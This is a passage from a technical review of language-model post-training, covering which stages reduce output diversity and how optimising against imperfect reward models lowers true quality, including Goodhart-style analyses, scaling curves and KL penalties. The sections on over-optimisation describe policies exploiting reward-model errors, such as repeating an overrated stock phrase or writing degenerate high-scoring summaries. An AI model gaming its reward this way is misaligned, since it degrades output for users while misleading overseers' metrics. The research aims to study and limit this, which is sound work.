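Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". They say that variety would be lost even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser, because the preference data already reflects raters' taste for conventional text. This taste affects a language model through preference training, which is either DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the claim is right, much of the variety should disappear at that stage. But in the open models that researchers have measured stage by stage, most of it disappears earlier.

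### Losses at each stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, each with 7 billion parameters. Two lineages, "Think" and "Instruct", go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning, the same three stages as OLMo-2. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Six other checkpoints go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

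Each checkpoint generated 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks. The researchers counted distinct word sequences, measured how much the responses differed in meaning, checked how often they contradicted each other, and estimated the effective number of different responses. To measure differences in meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

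The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed. The story rows come from a single creative-writing task. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured variety in a similar way on poems by Tulu 3 70B, another open model with published checkpoints.

| Model and task | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO | Left after DPO | DPO's share of the loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
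| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% | 34% | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Think, stories | 56% | 6% | 38% | 10% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, stories | 49% | 9% | 42% | 16% |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 54% | 22% | 24% | 29% |

The final round of reinforcement learning changed little, adding 4 points in the Think lineage and removing 5 in the Instruct one.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures fit the pattern. Tulu's diversity score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. DPO nearly halved the remaining score, but SFT had already lowered it by more than twice as many percentage points.

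Other studies also found that SFT reduces variety the most and that preference training reduces it somewhat further. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from four Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models. Responses to the same request were already very similar after SFT, and later stages made them only modestly more similar. The requests with the most similar responses after SFT were nearly the same ones at the end of training. Likewise, the OLMo-2 and Zephyr stories discussed earlier became more predictable almost entirely during SFT. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) instead measured how unpredictable each new response is to a model given the earlier ones, and found that the diversity of OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage, including DPO.

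### Why the stages don't map neatly onto causes

Each figure in the table depends on how much variety the earlier stages had left. The Think model may have lost only 4% at DPO because it had so little variety by then. Both Olmo lineages end with about the same share of the base model's variety (38% and 34%), so a gentler SFT stage might just have left more for DPO to remove. The Instruct lineage's 38% loss at SFT is a net figure. That model started from the Think lineage's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and further SFT on data from more sources restored some variety.

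Olmo's DPO data doesn't consist of human ratings, which is a bigger problem for testing the claim about raters. Some pairs come from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged others. The DPO column therefore measures the effect of preference training in general, and the effect of human typicality bias could be larger or smaller.

Some of the loss in the SFT column may also come from preference training. The Think model learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct model's data included answers by GPT-4. Those teachers had already been through post-training. If preference training had narrowed their writing, the models trained on their answers would pick up that narrowness, and it would appear in the table as a loss at SFT.

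The differences between tasks are harder to reconcile with typicality bias, which should matter most for open-ended requests such as stories. DPO removed only 18% of the variety that the Instruct model still had in its stories, compared with 71% on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. Good summaries of an article all have to report the same main fact, so DPO may have reduced variety on XSum by teaching the model to find that fact.

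The checkpoints that skipped SFT and DPO kept about 93% of the base model's variety on average. Their training had no KL penalty, so this seems to count against *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward itself. However, these checkpoints had changed much less than the final Think model. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school maths problems, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Longer or more effective training might have reduced their variety further.

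### Wrong answers and good answers

Some loss of variety is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers. A base model that gives eight different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than a model that always gets it right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones. If training lowers the first measure by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, then 60% of the fall comes from narrowing among correct answers and 40% from removing errors.

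Narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the fall in variety on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another.

Nobody can do this calculation for stories, because stories have no correct answer. The base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while those from the final Think and Instruct models contained about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the final models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so the base model's extra variety probably came partly from bad writing.

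The stories' wording became more varied even as their meanings became much more alike. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model. If training mainly pushed the model towards its most predictable phrases, those phrases should recur more often. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which can make base models repeat themselves and may have lowered the starting score.

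### Narrow fine-tuning data

A model that imitates a narrow set of example answers during SFT should produce a narrow range of answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that this is the main problem. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's genre, location and six other attributes. The stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among instruction-tuned models.

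In their own SFT runs, models that fitted the training answers more closely were less diverse, and adding more examples reduced diversity further. Larger models fit the examples better, which would explain why they lose more diversity. The losses in these runs can be explained without assuming that raters prefer typical text.

SFT can also increase variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models with the people whose answers the models were supposed to reproduce. Their measure, the collision ratio, is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and below 1 means too much. For example, if people split 50–50 between two options, two of them agree half the time. A model that splits 80–20 gives matching answers 0.8² + 0.2²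 = 68% of the time, so its collision ratio is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36.

On three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming problems, where a graded measure of similarity replaced exact matches, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

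One reason to expect this is that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore have roughly their variety. With less data, errors can make its output more or less varied than people's. These results are compatible with Springer and colleagues' because the two teams used different targets. Survey answers from thousands of people vary, whereas a typical instruction dataset has one polished answer per prompt.

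### Habits from pretraining

Models might also favour certain answers before any post-training. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that showed it the format "[topic] is a [something]". The examples included no metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model still clearly favoured one answer for four of them.

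The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12%. When it compared the topic to food ("Time is a sandwich"), the model kept describing time as a river. The model started using the sandwich image after the researchers repeated the metaphor five to seven times.

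Even the base model, which had no preference training, gave less varied answers after a chatbot-style greeting. Given a plain sentence to complete, it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its completions compared time to a river. Preference training on this model can't have caused that, though the base model's training data may have included plenty of chatbot text from the internet, from which it learned what usually follows such a greeting.

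This example may not be representative, because metaphors about time were among the least varied that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined. Their paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reassesses the claim by Jiang and colleagues that language models, including models from different developers, give similar answers to open-ended requests. Much of the measured similarity arose because the responses answered the same prompt, although some remained after the researchers accounted for this.

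Favourites from pretraining show that a model can favour rivers without typicality bias. They don't rule the bias out, because under the sharpening formula it amplifies whatever the reference model already produces most often, so the formula would also predict rivers.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models put too much probability on a few acceptable next tokens and ranked other acceptable tokens lower, among bad ones. Raising the temperature therefore adds nonsense along with variety. Small losses also compound. If each of 20 steps keeps 90% of the good continuations, only 12% remain at the end. These findings explain why changing the sampling settings doesn't fix the loss of variety, but they don't show which stage of training made the probabilities so uneven.

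### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, to increase variety. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The prompt can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 10%. In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from direct requests.

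Their explanation is that each kind of request has its own most typical answer. A request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a spread of jokes resembling the one learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were, on average, close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining dataset.

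Asking for several answers at once would probably help whatever had caused the collapse. A model writing its second joke can see the first and avoid it, whereas separate requests give it no such chance. To find out whether the probabilities matter, we need to compare Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the diversity of pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

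| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, but the probabilities seem to have helped with poems and stories. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities. They tested prompts on a set of open-ended questions, using a score that combines variety and quality. A plain request for all possible answers scored slightly higher than a version with probabilities when they collected 50 answers from Llama 8B (10.0% against 9.2%), and clearly higher with GPT-4o (11.0% against 8.7%). In a larger comparison across 18 models, asking for all answers at once roughly doubled the number of distinct answers, from 13.7 to 27.8 out of 50, but lowered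 their average quality score from 4.9 to 3.7.

The Tulu experiment is the best evidence on which stages of training remove the variety that Verbalized Sampling recovers. Verbalized Sampling scored about 30% at every stage, including straight after SFT, when direct prompting scored 20.8%. Tulu hadn't yet been through preference training at that point, so the prompt was recovering variety that its preference data couldn't have removed. After DPO, direct prompting scored only 10.8%, while Verbalized Sampling still scored about 30%, which suggests that the prompt can also recover much of the variety DPO removes.

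The prompt's success shows that post-training leaves a good deal of variety in the model, though this may not always be the case. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. With enough training, the models became worse at taking the other side even when told to. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view.

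### What share could typicality bias have?

In the table, preference training accounts for 6 to 38% of the loss of variety up to DPO, and typicality bias can explain only part of that. Preference training also narrows a model by rewarding real differences in quality, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that this usually has the larger effect. It seems plausible that typicality bias directly causes around a tenth of the total loss, and more than a third would be surprising in pipelines like these. Its total share could be higher if SFT data written by preference-trained models passes on the bias, but nobody has measured that. Typicality bias may well contribute to mode collapse, but the evidence doesn't support calling it a central cause.

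Dierking and colleagues' method could provide a much better estimate. They held the starting model and questions fixed while varying the strength of training, and in some runs flipped 25% or 45% of the preference labels. To isolate typicality bias, researchers could draw two training sets of the same size from human-rated pairs of responses that have separate measures of quality and length. One set would be a random sample. The other would be chosen so that, among pairs matched for quality and length, the more typical response wins exactly half the time.

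They would then train a reward model on each set, optimise the same SFT checkpoint against each model with the same β, and stop both runs at the same KL divergence. Any extra variety in the second policy would be what typicality bias had removed from the first. The difference should be largest for short answers such as jokes, where the sharpening exponent is highest. Repeating the experiment with more pairs would help to rule out noise, because errors from too little data should shrink as the dataset grows, while a bias shared by the raters would remain.

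## How does optimising an imperfect reward model lower true quality?

Training against a reward model can make responses worse as well as less varied, even while their scores keep rising. Quality can fall only if extreme errors in the reward model are more common than extreme quality, or if the errors grow as the policy's text moves away from the reward model's training data. If the errors were instead independent noise following a bell curve, stronger optimisation would improve quality by less than the scores suggest, but would never lower it.

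### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time, which is about the accuracy Razin and colleagues found for explicit reward models on new chat examples.

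Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score on average, and a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Each extra unit of proxy reward therefore raises expected true quality by half a unit. Gao and colleagues prove that if the variances differ, this fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had three times the variance of quality, each extra unit of proxy reward would add only a quarter of a unit.

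With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 100 random responses has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. Quality improves, but only about half as much as the score. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

The reward model gets worse at telling the remaining candidates apart. In this example, scores and quality have a correlation of 0.71 across all responses, but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this correlation slowly approaches zero as selection gets stricter. Quality still keeps rising, so a weak correlation among the top candidates doesn't mean that further selection does harm.

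### When stronger selection does harm

Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that a glitch adds 20 points to one response in 1,000, regardless of its quality. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling with this model.

| n | Chance that at least one candidate has the glitch | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
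| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

The reward model scores any response with the glitch above every response without it. If only one candidate has the glitch, that candidate wins, and its quality is only average. Quality recovers at 10,000 candidates because about ten of them have the glitch, and the reward model picks the best of those.

Quality does not recover in this way if larger samples keep producing larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the case where quality stays between 0 and 1 but errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. As selection gets stricter, average quality first rises, then falls back to its level without selection. By their rough rule for such errors, selecting more strictly than the top 14% of responses can be counterproductive, even if scores and quality have a correlation of 0.99.

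*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for errors that are independent of quality and whose extreme values are sufficiently more common than those of quality. The comparison with quality is essential because if error and quality had the same distribution, each would contribute half of a high score on average, however common extreme values were.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for such errors in practice. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which makes frequent extreme errors unlikely for that reward model. But 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that affects one response in 100,000, and reinforcement learning might still find it.

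Reward model errors that are independent of true quality can cancel the gain from selection, but they can't lower average quality below its starting point. The most over-optimised policy of Stiennon and colleagues wrote summaries containing phrases like "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp". These summaries look much worse than ordinary output from the starting model, so high scores must have been linked to bad text.

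El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the reward model's errors are linked to true quality. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but very large errors are more common among bad responses. As selection for high reward becomes stricter, the true quality of the selected responses falls without limit.

An ordinary correlation between error and quality would not be enough to make expected quality rise and then fall as the score increases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where quality and error follow bell curves but are correlated. Expected quality is then a straight-line function of the score, and it rises with the score whenever the two correlate positively across ordinary responses.

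Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline in true quality comes mainly from text unlike the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers are better up to 300 words, and few answers in the data are longer than that. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. Its scores would then be roughly right for ordinary answers but increasingly too high as the policy writes longer ones, so quality would rise at first and later fall.

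Optimisation also amplifies the reward model's errors, because a small gap in score becomes a large gap in probability. With the penalty weight β at 0.05, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of using a proxy grows exponentially as the penalty gets smaller.

A policy can sometimes exploit an error without moving far from the starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy can already be badly wrong about text the starting model often writes. If 5% of responses begin with an overrated stock phrase, a policy can use that phrase every time at a KL divergence of only ln(20), or about 3 nats. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that certain reward errors have a negligible effect on training and that others make true quality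 rise faster.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in enough detail to fit curves to it. Their gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described earlier. In each comparison, they labelled the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

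They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 and, separately, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

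best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln(d)).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but those letters already stand for the strength of typicality bias and of the KL penalty.)

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The gain disappears completely at d = a/b, which is twice as far in d and four times as far in KL divergence. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of the maximum scores gives a/(2b), but that is the location of the peak, not its height.)

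For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln(d). The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward equals b × d. The gain disappears at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table gives worked examples of both curves, using invented round numbers for the constants.

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
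|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

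Larger proxies had smaller values of b. For reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed with proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from the smaller b. In the example above, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and double its height, provided the formula still held at such large values of d.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives an average loss of ln(2), or 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times only lowered this to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

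In this setting, a larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy reward model's errors than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Part of the reason may be that training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average proxy reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further. KL divergence is therefore a poor way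 to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Independent bell-curve noise can't produce these curves, because the gold reward would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward term mainly to unfamiliar text, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately.

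### How exact is the KL formula for best-of-n?

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence for best-of-n from the formula given earlier, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, rather than measuring it. Stiennon and colleagues had stated this formula in a footnote.

The KL formula can be derived from u, the fraction of the starting model's responses that a given response outscores. For a random response from that model, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this density over best-of-n responses, which is ln(n) plus (n − 1) times the average of ln(u). That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

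This treats u as continuous, as if no single response had a noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound in general. Suppose a model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. The best of four is good 15 times out of 16, which is a KL divergence of 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, while the true value never exceeds ln(2), about 0.69, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives the good answer.

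The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is much less than 1. Long responses easily meet this condition. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of about 10^−87, so the condition holds even at n = 60,000. For one-word answers, multiple-choice questions or a policy that has already lost most of its variety, the formula can greatly overstate how far the policy has moved. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the probability of the winning response, and it came close to the true value in their examples.

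### How preference data limits the gain

The curves show where quality peaks for a particular proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

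√(the smaller of ln(M) and K).

They derive this from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so choosing with this data can't beat picking the best of about 2pM suitable responses. This limits the gain over the average reward to about σ × √(2 ln(2pM)). The KL budget sets a second limit of σ × √(2K), however good the data is. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the lower limit.

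The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3. The proxies started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to all 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any value of n.

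They also tried "tilting", which reweights the same responses by the exponential of their proxy score. This approximates the policy that maximises a KL-penalised reward. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the peaks in some of their settings, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Proxy, labels and method | √ln(M) | ln(M) | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
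| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiments clearly show that returns to more data diminish quickly. The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

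Under the proposed law, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln(M) from 6.9 to 12.6. If the KL budget is large enough not to be a constraint, the achievable gain rises by only about 35%, because √(12.6/6.9) ≈ 1.35. Doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The 35% figure assumes the simplest form of the law. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the more detailed bound, which replaces ln(M) with ln(1 + 2pM), rises by about 69% over the same range. The fitted curves also add a constant to the square-root term, so the measured gains need not grow by 35% either.

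The experiment varied the number of prompts together with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data was trained on only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of topics, and 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might have produced a higher peak.

The test of the KL limit is also incomplete. Best-of-8,192 uses at most 8 nats, or about ln(3,000). Taken literally, the simple law predicts that gains should have stopped growing once the proxies had more than about 3,000 comparisons, but they kept growing up to 300,000. A small p could explain this, because it would make the data limit much lower than ln(M).

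The law describes how high true quality peaks, but not how it falls afterwards. In the theoretical model, the ideal proxy gives an average score to any response the comparisons provide no information about, so a policy gains nothing by moving towards such responses. A trained reward model instead extrapolates from its training responses, and some of its scores are much too high. This extrapolation causes over-optimisation, much of which a more conservative reward model trained on the same data could in principle avoid.

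### What a synthetic gold standard can hide

The decline in quality is almost certainly real, even though both sets of experiments measure quality with another reward model. Stiennon and colleagues asked human labellers to compare summaries from policies at several levels of optimisation with human-written ones. With more optimisation, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

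The exact curves are less certain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture. But a larger model can still share the proxy's biases, and the experiment would then miss them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this weakness also applies to any conclusion about deployed systems, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge the weakness too.

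In one of their examples, they used best-of-n with a small proxy reward model to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was an answer about tornadoes that scored −0.34, which looks like over-optimisation. But the gold model also rewarded a bad response to this question. It gave the best of 30,000, a wordy answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, a score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

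A shared bias can also make true quality appear to peak later than it does. Suppose the gold model gives undeserved credit for predictable text, and during part of training the policy's responses lose 0.2 in true quality but gain 0.3 in undeserved credit. The gold reward rises by 0.1, so the researchers would record an improvement even though true quality had already begun to fall.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) shows that the choice of judge can hide over-optimisation. It trained and evaluated policies in three ways: with human preferences, with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels included random noise, and with a single GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and judge. As optimisation increased, win rates rose and then fell with human preferences and with the simulated pool. They didn't fall with the single GPT-4 judge, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that much more optimisation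 was safe. That judge also rated best-of-1,024 far above reinforcement learning. With human preferences, reinforcement learning did better, winning 55% of comparisons against a reference model, while best-of-1,024 won 51%.

This GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators about 68% of the time, slightly more often than the pool did (65%) or another human would (66%). A judge that agrees well with humans on ordinary responses may therefore still fail to detect over-optimisation.

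The researchers suggest that human labels produce more over-optimisation partly because they are inconsistent, which makes the proxy worse. Some evidence supports this. Policies trained on the single judge's labels won 50% of comparisons judged by people, while those trained on the noisy pool won only 43%, about the same as the starting model. The decline may therefore be missing partly because consistent labels produced a better proxy, and partly because using the same judge for training and evaluation hid it. Noise can't fully explain over-optimisation, because Gao and colleagues found it with noiseless labels.

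Aouad and colleagues chose gold and proxy models from different families. This should reduce the biases that both models share from pretraining, but not those that the proxy learns from the gold model's labels.

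## Does staying close to the reference model prevent over-optimisation?

Staying close to the reference model reduces over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. A KL penalty tends to help when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge, partly because it stops the policy from moving further away before quality has fallen far. But it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and a policy can in principle exploit some of them while its KL divergence from the reference model is still very small. When a program checks the answers, many developers now leave the penalty out.

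### The case for a penalty

Reward models usually train on responses from the reference model or similar models, so their scores should be most accurate for text of that kind. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near such text. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds a second purpose, to preserve what the reference model had already learned.

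According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores only the finished response, but the penalty applies at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, the log-probabilities differ by 6.2. Multiplying this by a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.31 for that token. A response full of such tokens, like the "stubbornly postponees" summaries, would need a very high score to outweigh the penalties.

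Staying close to the reference model discourages the policy from exploiting reward errors on text that the reference model rarely writes. It does much less to stop the policy from exploiting errors on common text. For example, the policy could use a stock phrase that the reward model overrates every time, and this would add only 3 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model.

Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model with a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their law, the achievable gain depends on the smaller of the budget and that logarithm, so a budget above the logarithm adds a risk of over-optimisation without raising the limit. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the recommended budget by only about 5.7 nats. However, they tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses.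 Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a budget in nats wouldn't carry over to it.

### The penalty as early stopping

If the penalty steered the policy towards better behaviour, a penalised policy should have a higher gold score than an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested this at several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, and found no measurable improvement. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, so penalised runs followed the same curve as unpenalised ones and settled at an earlier point on it.

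The penalised policies reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. Measured against the gold model, the extra proxy reward was all error, so the researchers used no penalty in their other experiments.

The earlier worked example of reinforcement learning (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) shows why the strength of the penalty, β, matters. The gold reward peaks at 1.48, at a KL divergence of 55 nats. It is only 1.17 if a strong penalty makes the policy settle at 10 nats, and 0.99 if a weak one lets it reach 200 nats. Choosing β well requires a trustworthy measure of quality, as does choosing when to stop.

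Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This slowed the growth in KL divergence even without an explicit penalty and, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, seemed to produce less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did.

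### High rewards at a small distance

A small KL divergence from the reference model limits how much a policy's average behaviour can change, but it still allows rare responses to become much more common. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can therefore fail to prevent over-optimisation if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

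Suppose the reference model's average score is 0, and its chance of writing a response that scores above some large number t is 1/t³. Another policy could write such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. These responses score more than t, so they add more than t × 10/t = 10 points to the average, however large t is. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of how many times more common these responses have become. As t increases, 10/t shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the KL divergence approaches zero.

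The table gives results for three values of t. The last column assumes that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. In that case, a KL divergence of K can change average quality by at most √(2K).

| Score threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence | Largest possible change in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 1.5 |
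| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 0.02 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by more than 10, but in the last row true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a huge gain in proxy reward that brings almost no real benefit. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 500 nats, and raising the average by 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

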